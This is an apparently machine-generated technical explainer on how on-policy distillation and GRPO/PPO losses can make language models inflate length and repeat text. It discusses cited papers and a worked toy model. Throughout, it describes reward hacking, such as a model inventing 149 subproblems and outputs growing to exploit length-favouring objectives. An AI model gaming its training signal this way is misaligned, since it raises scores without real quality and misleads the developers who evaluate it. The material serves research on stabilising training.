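# How models trained on their own outputs come to exploit objectives that favour length and repetition

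## What it means for a model to train on its own outputs

Developers now train many language models partly on text that those models have just written. The model answers a prompt, a scoring rule rates the answer, and an update to the model's parameters makes highly rated text more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of training text. If the scoring rule favours long or repetitive answers, even slightly and by accident, the next batch can contain more of them, and the following update is based on that batch.

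In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on its own answers to maths problems, with a larger model scoring every step. After training, one test question asked for the value of ω at which an oscillator obeying ẍ + 4x = cos(ωt) resonates. The small model found the right answer, 2, early in its response but kept writing. It made up another subproblem in the style of the prompt, answered it, and continued until it had invented 149 of them and written "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The software cut it off at 31,744 tokens. The grader marked the response wrong because its last boxed answer was not the answer to the original question.

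This is an extreme case, which Yu and colleagues picked from problems on which this model failed all eight attempts and a model trained with their own corrected method passed all eight. But the small model was already bad at stopping, and training on its own outputs made it worse on average too. Its responses across nine maths benchmarks averaged 13,465 tokens before the training and 22,395 after it.

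### Generating text and stopping

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far (together, the prefix) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the step. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, and here the policy is the model being trained. The notation $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. A rollout is one complete response that the policy generates during training.

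The vocabulary includes a special end token, often written EOS, and a response ends when this token is sampled. At every position, the model divides a total probability of one between the end token and all the other tokens. If it gives the end token too small a share, it keeps writing even after it has answered the question.

To limit computation, engineers set a generation budget, the maximum number of tokens in a rollout. Yu and colleagues allowed 7,168 in training and 31,744 in testing. A rollout that reaches the budget before producing an end token is truncated. Some truncation is normal. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of all rollouts hit the limit for a student with 1.5 billion parameters, and about 23% for one with 7 billion, during an early phase when accuracy was still improving. But a truncated rollout often lacks a final answer and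 always lacks an end token, so the update cannot use it to reinforce stopping.

### The policy-gradient update

Most of the training methods in question adjust the parameters by a policy gradient. For each sampled token, the update adds a small step proportional to

$$A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the sampled token's log-probability fastest. The size of the advantage $A_t$ determines how far the parameters move, and the token becomes more likely in that context if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full update sums these steps over every token of every rollout in the batch.

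Since the probabilities must sum to one, lowering one token's probability raises the probability of others. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the update acted on the logits directly, with step size $\eta$ and a sampled token of probability $p$, that token's logit would change by $\eta A_t(1-p)$ and the logit of every other token $j$ by $-\eta A_t p_j$. So when the advantage $A_t$ is negative, every other token's logit rises in proportion to the probability that token already had. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that the update therefore barely raises the logit of a better alternative if the student gives it almost no probability.

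Suppose a model should stop, but it gives 70% probability to a token that starts one unnecessary sentence, 29.9% to a token that starts another, and 0.1% to the end token. Penalising the first token raises the second token's logit about 300 times as much as the end token's, so the update does little to encourage stopping.

### Three ways to choose the text and the score

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that one gradient formula covers a wide range of training methods if the source of the text and the number multiplying each token's gradient can vary.

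In supervised training, the model learns from fixed text written by people or another model, and the multiplier is 1 for every token. If the examples finish with an end token, that token gets the same weight as the rest, so the model learns to stop where the examples stop. If the model starts to ramble, it still trains on the same examples, because its outputs do not affect them.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on responses it has sampled itself, called rollouts. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If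 all four are correct or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so a pointless digression in a correct solution gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

On-policy distillation (OPD) also works on rollouts but scores each token separately. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. In OPD the student writes the response, and the teacher, reading the same prefix, computes how probable it finds each token that the student chose. The advantage is

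$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the teacher gives a token 60% and the student gave it 30%, the advantage is log 2, about +0.69. If the teacher gives it 1% and the student gave it 50%, the advantage is about −3.9, and there is no lower limit as the teacher's probability approaches zero. The teacher writes nothing of its own in this basic version. It only scores what the student wrote.

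Averaged over the student's own text, these advantages measure (with the sign reversed) how far the two models are apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\Big].$$

This quantity is the reverse KL divergence, which OPD tries to minimise. It is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's text, whereas forward KL averages over the teacher's. Reverse KL heavily penalises the student for writing text that is unlikely under the teacher, but it only weakly pushes the student to learn text that is likely under the teacher and that the student never writes.

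Implementations differ in how much of the teacher's prediction they use. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, replaces the usual advantage in a reinforcement-learning loss with the log-ratio above. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek does this because scoring only the sampled token yields noisy gradients and can make training unstable. The extra information may matter less when the student and teacher come from the same original model. In *MOPD* (2026), where they did, the sampled-token form and a form using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens produced almost the same training curves.

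Whether data are "on-policy" depends on where the text came from, not on how it is scored. On-policy data are rollouts from the current policy, regenerated as training proceeds, while fixed data are collected once. A model can therefore train on its own outputs without being on-policy. In rejection-based fine-tuning, for example, developers sample answers from a model at the start, keep the correct ones and train on that collection with a multiplier of 1. The online variant uses the same multiplier but draws fresh answers from the current policy, so each update can change the text used in the next one. Stale data, such as rollouts from a version of the model a few updates old, fall in between. Song and Zheng note that having the teacher score these rollouts again updates the scores but leaves the text unchanged.

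### Why developers train on-policy

The main reason to train a model on its own outputs is that, in use, it has to continue from its own mistakes. If a student model learned to solve equations by imitating flawless solutions and then makes a sign error in line three, it has had no training on how to write line four. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the teacher provides guidance at that point.

Song and Zheng trace the argument to DAgger, a 2011 algorithm for training a learner to imitate an expert. Suppose the learner errs with a small probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the expert has shown it. By step $t$, the chance that it has already erred is roughly ε$t$, and if it never recovers, every later step may go wrong too. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of errors can grow like ε$T^2$ instead of ε$T$, which is a large difference for responses of thousands of tokens.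 Querying the expert in the situations the learner actually reaches improves the bound, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. This condition is important for language models because a teacher given a bad prefix may simply continue it.

How much OPD helps depends on the pair of models. When the student's and teacher's predictions already overlapped heavily, Yu and colleagues found that OPD raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7%, while GRPO with the same number of rollouts reached 37.8%. With a mismatched pair, the one behind the 149 subproblems, OPD left accuracy at 6.9%, while GRPO raised it to 16.3%. Researchers also disagree about whether the rollouts need to be fresh. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) has the subtitle "Distilling on Offline Student Rollouts Is Often Better".

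Even so, OPD has become a standard part of training for large open-weight models. Yu and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among its users. A typical recipe is to train separate specialists by reinforcement learning and then merge them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a single student learns from experts in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following by minimising reverse KL on its own rollouts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses more than 40 teachers in the last stage of training. In GLM-5, later rounds of reinforcement learning had eroded skills from earlier ones, so its developers use OPD to restore them, with earlier versions of the model as teachers.

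Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, describe merging several teachers this way as increasingly common in frontier development. The named examples all come from developers who publish their training methods, so they show little about how widely closed laboratories use on-policy distillation. In the paper's maths experiments, however, students nearly matched their teachers on the kind of problem they had trained on, but scored 2.45% to 16.25% below the original model on harder ones.

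### How the policy comes to shape its own training

Luo and colleagues write the OPD update as an average over prefixes and tokens, which makes the feedback visible. Spelled out as a sum, the update is proportional to

$$\sum_{s} d_\theta(s) \sum_{y} A(s,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is a prefix, $y$ is a possible next token, and $d_\theta(s)$ records how often the policy's rollouts pass through that prefix. Updating $\theta$ therefore also changes which prefixes appear in training and how often. The length feedback loop combines this dependence of the data on the policy with an advantage that is higher for long or repetitive text, whatever the reason.

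The feedback cycle requires both a loss that favours length and a policy that trains on its own rollouts. If the loss favours long examples but the dataset is fixed, the model becomes wordy but the dataset does not change. If a policy trains on its own rollouts under a score that does not depend on length, it may drift a little, but nothing pushes it consistently towards longer text. When both conditions hold, each update makes long rollouts more common, and they then supply more of the material for the next update. A single long rollout can supply most of that material. If three rollouts finish after 500 tokens each and a fourth runs to a budget of 7,168, the fourth contributes 83% of the tokens, and therefore 83% of the terms in a loss that averages over all tokens. When responses grow during training without a matching gain in quality, the result is called length inflation. Whether a small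 preference for length fades or keeps growing depends on how strong it is relative to whatever counteracts it.

Luo et al. and Yu et al. both describe the student's behaviour here as "hacking" the teacher's signal. Reward hacking usually means that training raises a model's score without delivering what the designers wanted the score to measure, or even while damaging it. The model doesn't have to intend this, since an update that follows the score is enough.

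## How a small preference for length can take over training

The on-policy distillation update above is a sum over prefixes. Let $\Delta_\theta(s)$ stand for its inner sum, the total push on the parameters at one prefix $s$. Luo and colleagues separate the prefixes that lie inside repetitive passages, the set $R$, from all the others:

$$g(\theta) \propto \sum_{s \notin R} d_\theta(s)\,\Delta_\theta(s) \;+\; \sum_{s \in R} d_\theta(s)\,\Delta_\theta(s).$$

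Each prefix's contribution to the gradient is the product of how often rollouts visit it, $d_\theta(s)$, and how strongly the objective pushes the model there. A strong push towards more repetition therefore has little effect while hardly any rollouts repeat themselves.

With fixed data, the frequency with which each prefix is visited stays constant. With on-policy data, a mistaken push towards rambling puts more rambling into the next batch, so the second sum grows even if the push at each prefix stays the same.

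In distillation with per-token scores, the update does not account for how it will change the text the model generates. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) specifies that gradients do not pass through the sampling of rollouts. Each step treats the current text as fixed and adjusts the token probabilities on it. The resulting change in how often the policy reaches each context appears only when it generates its next batch.

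### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how the two factors interact. Normal rollouts have 500 tokens, looping rollouts have 8,000, and a fraction $q$ of rollouts loop. If every token counts equally in the update, the looping rollouts' share of it is

$$S(q) = \frac{8000\,q}{8000\,q + 500\,(1-q)}.$$

This share, $S(q)$, is 14% when 1% of rollouts loop and 80% when 20% do. We can model training by changing the log-odds of looping, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, by $S(q) - 0.3$ in each round. The share represents an objective that accidentally favours looping, and 0.3 represents everything that works against it.

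The two balance when looping rollouts supply 30% of the tokens, which happens at $q \approx 2.6\%$. Looping dies out below that value of $q$ and takes over above it. If every response counts equally, rather than every token, the looping share of the update is $q$, so the threshold is 30%.

| How the update weights text | Looping at start | After 10 rounds | After 20 | After 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
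| Tokens equally, fresh rollouts | 2.7% | 3.3% | 16% | 77% |
| Tokens equally, fresh rollouts | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Tokens equally, text frozen at the start | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Responses equally, fresh rollouts | 2.7% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The first and third rows start with the same policy and the same preference for looping. When the text is frozen, looping rollouts always supply 30.7% of the tokens, so the log-odds creep up by the same small amount each round. With fresh rollouts, each increase in looping makes the next one larger. (Freezing a real run's data tests for the same difference.)

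*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives exact equations for a related coupling in reinforcement learning. The learner must pick the right action in each of two situations, using some shared parameters. If $u$ is the probability of the right action, the size of the gradient is proportional to $1-u$ under supervised training and to $u(1-u)$ when the learner samples its own actions. The extra $u$ appears because the learner can only reinforce an action it tries, so at a probability of 1%, the on-policy gradient is a hundred times smaller than the supervised one.

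This, combined with interference through the shared parameters, produced long plateaus, which supervised training or uniformly random actions removed. The paper calls the two ingredients "relatively innocuous in isolation". The coupling delays useful learning there and speeds up a harmful change in the length feedback loop, but in both cases the learner's own behaviour determines how fast it learns.

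### Why a collapse can follow a long calm phase

In the table's first row, looping takes 15 rounds to rise from 2.7% to 5% and only 12 more to pass 90%, although the rule stays the same throughout. The two forces nearly cancel close to the threshold, so an engineer watching average length would see almost no change for the first ten rounds. This pattern fits the distillation runs in which Luo and colleagues saw truncation jump within about 30 steps, although the teacher and the loss had not changed.

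A run could cross such a threshold because the policy drifts slowly or just by chance. Luo and colleagues sampled four rollouts for each of 64 prompts, or 256 per batch, so a threshold of 2.6% would be about seven looping rollouts. One batch could easily contain four and the next nine.

A sudden jump in truncation does not prove a feedback loop. Suppose a model finishes its answer after 500 tokens and then has a constant probability of stopping at each further token, with a budget of 7,168 tokens. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, only 0.1% of rollouts reach the budget, but if it is 1 in 10,000, 51% do. A smooth decline in the stopping probability can therefore look like a sudden collapse on a chart of truncation rates, even if the training data have no effect on the decline.

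Collapse can also be gradual. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) distilled the final version of K2-Horizon, a model with 7 billion parameters, into its own pretrained checkpoint. Late in training, almost all rollouts filled the token budget. The change was fairly abrupt in the standard run and more gradual in a run that treated the models' different end tokens as equivalent. They leave the cause of this late collapse open.

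### Counting tokens or counting responses

The weighting rule moved the toy model's threshold from 2.6% to 30%, and real training code includes both versions. For a group of $G$ responses with lengths $|o_i|$ and token losses $\ell_{i,t}$, the original GRPO averages within each response first, while *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages over all tokens at once:

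$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t} \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}.$$

In the earlier example, the 7,168-token rollout supplies 83% of the loss under the second formula but only 25% under the first. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, warns that the second formula may bias training towards long trajectories.

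DAPO's developers nevertheless chose token weighting to control length. In their runs, very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and averaging within each response made the penalty on each of those tokens too small. Response length and randomness rose in an unhealthy way. Switching to token weighting raised their score on the AIME 2024 maths competition only from 41 to 42, but they report steadier training and healthier growth in length.

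So token weighting amplifies whatever the objective does to long responses, but does not favour length by itself. If looping text gets a negative advantage, token weighting suppresses it faster, and if the advantage is positive, a few looping rollouts can dominate the update. DAPO used a correctness reward, under which endless gibberish normally fails. The toy model instead uses an objective that rewards looping, as some per-token scores do.

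Averaging within a response also has a weakness, related to the length term in GRPO. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how filler can dilute a penalty. If the mistakes in a wrong answer add up to an advantage of −100, the average is −0.2 over 500 tokens but only −0.0125 if neutral filler extends the answer to 8,000 tokens.

### What the generation budget does

A budget limits how much text a single looping rollout can add to the update. In the toy model, a budget of 2,000 tokens instead of 8,000 would raise the token-weighted threshold from 2.6% to 9.7%, and a budget of 32,000 would lower it to 0.7%. (This assumes that normal answers still take 500 tokens. On hard problems, a short budget also cuts off reasoning that would have reached the right answer.)

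The budget also removes examples of stopping, since truncated rollouts contain no end token to reinforce. In the table's first row, the batch starts with about one natural ending per 720 tokens, but by round 25 it has one per 27,000. Even if the objective rewards those endings, they are then a tiny part of the update.

In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with Qwen3 models, the student's probability of producing its usual end token at the last position of a rollout fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero. After that, training rarely samples that token, so it has few chances to reinforce it. Scoring the whole vocabulary, which they did not test, removes the sampling noise, but they note that each token's gradient is still weighted by the student's probability for that token.

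### What works against the loop

An outcome reward can counteract length growth if truncated answers lose it. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives a clear example. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a budget of 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of the responses hit the limit at first. A truncated response has no final answer and scores 0, so the expected reward on a prompt is

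$$P(\text{not truncated}) \times \text{accuracy of the finished responses}.$$

A model that finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right scores 30%. If it finishes 90% and gets 45% of them right, it scores 40.5%. In the first 100 steps of training, overall accuracy similarly rose because truncation fell sharply, even though accuracy on the finished responses dropped.

The developers then removed this pressure by leaving truncated responses out of the group's average and giving them an advantage of zero, so that failing to finish carried no penalty. Accuracy on finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses climbed steadily and overall training accuracy fell. The developers call this "a form of reward hacking". When they later allowed 32,000 tokens, the models trained with and without the penalty were equally accurate. The final recipe keeps the penalty, and its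 first stage cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with accuracy roughly unchanged.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, also found that ignoring, or masking, truncated responses makes length grow faster. They wanted longer answers because hard programming problems seemed to need them, but they did not mask responses that ended in repetition. In their coding experiments, masking a random 30% of the eligible responses increased growth almost as much as masking all of them. *DAPO* reports that masking raised its AIME score from 30 to 36. Its developers argue that the truncation penalty also falls on long but sound reasoning. Their main setup allowed 20,480 tokens, so truncation may have meant something different there than in Skywork's runs, although the two projects differ in other ways too.

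A tight length limit can favour shorter answers even when developers don't give truncated responses special treatment. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit the limit at the start of reinforcement learning, and the share then fell quickly and stayed low.

A reward for the final answer does not always restrain length. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes a small Llama model that learned arithmetic word problems from both a correctness reward and a teacher's per-token scores. The gradient from the reward was about 10,000 times larger than the teacher's, so the teacher's preference for brief, structured answers no longer had much effect. Any continuation that eventually reached the right number earned credit. Responses kept growing, and the reward collapsed to 0.072. A method that put the two gradients on a similar scale and limited where they could conflict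 reached 0.822.

The restraining force can also weaken during a collapse, whereas it stays at 0.3 in the toy model. A group in which every response scores 0 provides no training signal in GRPO. If 93% of rollouts are truncated and each group has four members, about three quarters of the groups contain only truncated responses, assuming the rollouts are independent, and those groups add no pressure to finish. A reward that falls gradually with length would still give their responses different scores.

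### The general theory of models that shift their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory for models that influence the data they learn from. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining then means

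$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a data point $Z$. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

Whether retraining settles down depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit, with the shift measured as the minimum average distance one would have to move the data points. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's gradient changes when the data or the parameters change. The third number, $\gamma$, is a lower bound on how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

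$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Each retraining then brings two different starting models closer together, multiplying the distance between them by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance. In the toy model, by contrast, each round near the balance point multiplies the distance from balance by about 1.21, so a small lead for looping grows.

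The same comparison of strengths applies to language models, where a loop is safer if the data shift little when the policy changes and if the loss strongly favours one answer. The theory also explains why it helps to add text that does not depend on the policy. If half of every batch comes from a fixed set, the same parameter change shifts the batch half as far, which halves $\varepsilon$. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) applies these ideas to language models and cites earlier findings that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise repeated training on generated text.

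Perdomo and colleagues prove that training also converges when the data is regenerated after every gradient step, under a stricter limit on $\varepsilon$. But *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) warns that deploying new models too often can shift the data so much that training has trouble converging. On-policy training of language models comes close to deploying a new model at every step, since it replaces its data almost that often.

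The guarantee does not carry over to neural networks. It requires strong convexity, meaning that the loss has a single minimum and at least some fixed positive curvature everywhere, and the losses of neural networks do not have this shape in their parameters. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case without strong convexity in which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids the requirement by assuming that the data change smoothly with the model's predictions instead of its parameters. That assumption may also fit length poorly, because a drop in stopping probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is a tiny change in prediction but raises truncation from 0.1% to 51% in the earlier example.

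*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds approximately stable solutions without assuming that the data change smoothly. But a stable model can still be bad. For example, if a policy fills the budget on every prompt and every response scores 0, GRPO has no signal for updating the policy, so the next round produces the same text.

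## Reinforcement learning losses and rewards that favour length

Even when a reward depends only on the final answer, the loss formula that turns rewards into model updates can favour length. This mostly affects how long wrong answers become. Developers also sometimes reward length on purpose, hoping that the model will reason for longer, but this can reward any tokens, including repeated ones.

Much of this research began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the growth may instead come from the GRPO loss.

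### The division by response length in GRPO

For a prompt $x$ with $G$ sampled responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$, GRPO maximises the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}, \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big).$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $m_{i,t}$ is the contribution of its token $t$. The ratio

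$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid x, o_{i,<t})}$$

compares a token's current probability with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the policy that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as the trainer reuses one batch for several updates. Clipping stops the update from pushing a token's probability much further once the ratio has moved by more than $\epsilon$ in the direction of the advantage. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a fixed reference model.

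At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so each token's gradient has the weight $A_i/|o_i|$, omitting the common factor $1/G$. In a group of two right and two wrong responses, the advantages are +1 for the right ones and −1 for the wrong ones. If each pair has one response of 200 tokens and one of 2,000, tokens in the short wrong answer get a weight of −0.005 and tokens in the long one get −0.0005. The update therefore discourages the long wrong answer a tenth as strongly per token. For the right answers the weights are +0.005 and +0.0005, so the update favours the short one.

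To see how this affects stopping, suppose the two wrong answers share their first 199 tokens, then one ends and the other continues, and the model gives each option a probability of 50%. By the rule for logits given earlier, the short response lowers the end token's logit by 0.0025 and the long one raises it by 0.00025, a net fall of 0.00225. The continuing token's logit rises by 0.00225. Without the division by length, both responses have a weight of −1 and the changes cancel.

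The division therefore pushes the model towards writing more once a response has gone wrong and towards stopping once it has reached the right answer, even where stopping and continuing lead to the same reward. If continuing gives the model a better chance of correcting itself, the rewards also differ, and that difference can outweigh the effect of the division.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree about the direction of the effect but dispute this explanation. They object that a longer response increases both the sum over tokens and the number it is divided by. In the example, the long wrong answer does get the same total weight as the short one, −1. But the choice between stopping and continuing happens at a single position, where only the per-token weights matter. Their proof that GRPO usually reinforces the shorter of two right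 answers more strongly also relies on the ratio of their lengths, which comes from the same division.

### How the direction depends on accuracy

The effect reverses between right and wrong answers, so accuracy should influence whether responses get longer or shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that high accuracy shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them. If so, the feedback loop weakens as the model improves but persists on problems it cannot solve.

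GRPO only partly fits this picture. Fatemi and colleagues show that if $k$ of $N$ responses are right, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}.$$

When one answer out of eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven wrong answers gets −0.38. These advantages sum to about zero, as they do in every group with both right and wrong answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues judge that the length bias has little effect on GRPO training because right and wrong answers roughly balance like this.

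If all the responses in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero, so dividing by length has no effect. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced a mixture of right and wrong answers.

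Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because the KL penalty was the only term left in the loss and short responses incur less of it. So for GRPO, the claim that the loop persists on unsolved problems applies only to problems that the model solves occasionally, unless something other than the correctness reward distinguishes some wrong answers from others.

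### PPO and negative rewards

In the same paper, a model of the same kind did write longer and longer responses to four unsolvable problems under proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is an older method that trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from each prefix. Its advantages come from the changes in that prediction:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

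Here $V(s_t)$ is the predicted reward at prefix $s_t$, and $r_t$ is zero until the last token, which receives the whole reward $r$. The constant $\lambda$, often 0.95, controls how far credit or blame reaches back from the end of the response. If the prediction hardly changes over the response, most of the signal comes from $R$, the difference between the reward and the last prediction. A token $d$ places before the end then gets an advantage of about $\lambda^d R$.

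Suppose a model can either stop now or write another 100 tokens, and the surprise at the end is −0.5 either way. Stopping gets an advantage of −0.5. The token that continues the response gets only about −0.003, because the surprise is multiplied by 0.95 for each of the 100 tokens, and $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006. The update therefore moves probability away from the end token, even in code that never divides by length. If the surprise is positive, the update favours stopping.

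Fatemi and colleagues express this as a result about the average loss, which for a response of $T$ tokens is roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

With $R = -0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the formula gives a loss of 0.05 for 200 tokens and 0.005 for 2,000. In their experiment, every response earned −0.5, and the policy loss fell as the responses grew. Under the formula, the loss falls whenever responses lengthen, whatever the cause, so this correlation alone does not show that minimising the loss drove the growth, although they present it as direct evidence. The argument about the end token gives a better reason to expect growth.

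Their theorem also assumes that $R$ keeps the same sign as the reward. A value model that had learned to predict −0.5 on these hopeless problems would make no prediction error, which would leave almost no push towards longer responses. How long the growth lasts may therefore depend on how fast the value model learns.

With $\lambda = 1$, every token receives the final surprise in full, so this preference disappears. Fatemi and colleagues still advise against that setting, because errors in the value model then add up over the response and make training noisy.

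Their results on solvable problems fit the predicted reversal. They trained on three sets of four competition problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Under both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. In a separate experiment, they trained two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with PPO on only eight maths problems. Average response length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the larger one. Accuracy fell by about one to three percentage points on the three maths benchmarks and rose by more than that on a science benchmark. They selected checkpoints that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy, so these figures are better evidence of what is achievable than of what training does by default.

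### Taking the division out

Liu, Chen and colleagues identify a second bias in GRPO, which comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. This multiplies the centred rewards by about 3 when one in eight answers to a question is right, and by 2 when four in eight are right. The division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, but it does not favour length.

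Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. It replaces $|o_i|$ with a constant $C$, such as the generation budget, and $A_i$ with the centred reward $\tilde{A}_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$. With $\tilde{m}_{i,t}$ for the token's contribution after that change, the objective is the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t} \tilde{m}_{i,t}.$$

DAPO's token-weighted loss divides by the total number of tokens in the group. In the four-response example, the three rules give these weights to each token, again without the factor $1/G$:

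| Loss | Divides by | 200-token answers | 2,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The response's own length | ±0.005 | ±0.0005 |
| DAPO | The group's total tokens | ±0.00091 | ±0.00091 |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant, here 3,000 | ±0.00017 | ±0.00017 |

Only the differences within a row matter, because the learning rate can compensate for the overall scale. DAPO and Dr. GRPO both give every token in a group the same weight, whether it comes from a short or a long answer. But DAPO gives each token less weight in a group of long responses than in a group of short ones. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

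Both corrections remove one preference for length, but they also let long responses dominate the batch, as in the token-weighted version of the toy model. This makes training more sensitive to any remaining preference for length.

GRPO's division by response length also appears in PPO code. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source PPO codebases, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. All five averaged the loss over each response's length, although the PPO formula sums over tokens. Some of this code is older than GRPO, and they suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where text fills contexts of a fixed length, so averaging only divides the loss by a constant. Researchers who believe they are using unbiased PPO may therefore be dividing by length as GRPO does.

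To test their correction, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under both GRPO and the corrected loss, Dr. GRPO, responses grew longer while the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, but Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and reasoning performance did not fall. A Llama model showed a similar contrast. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

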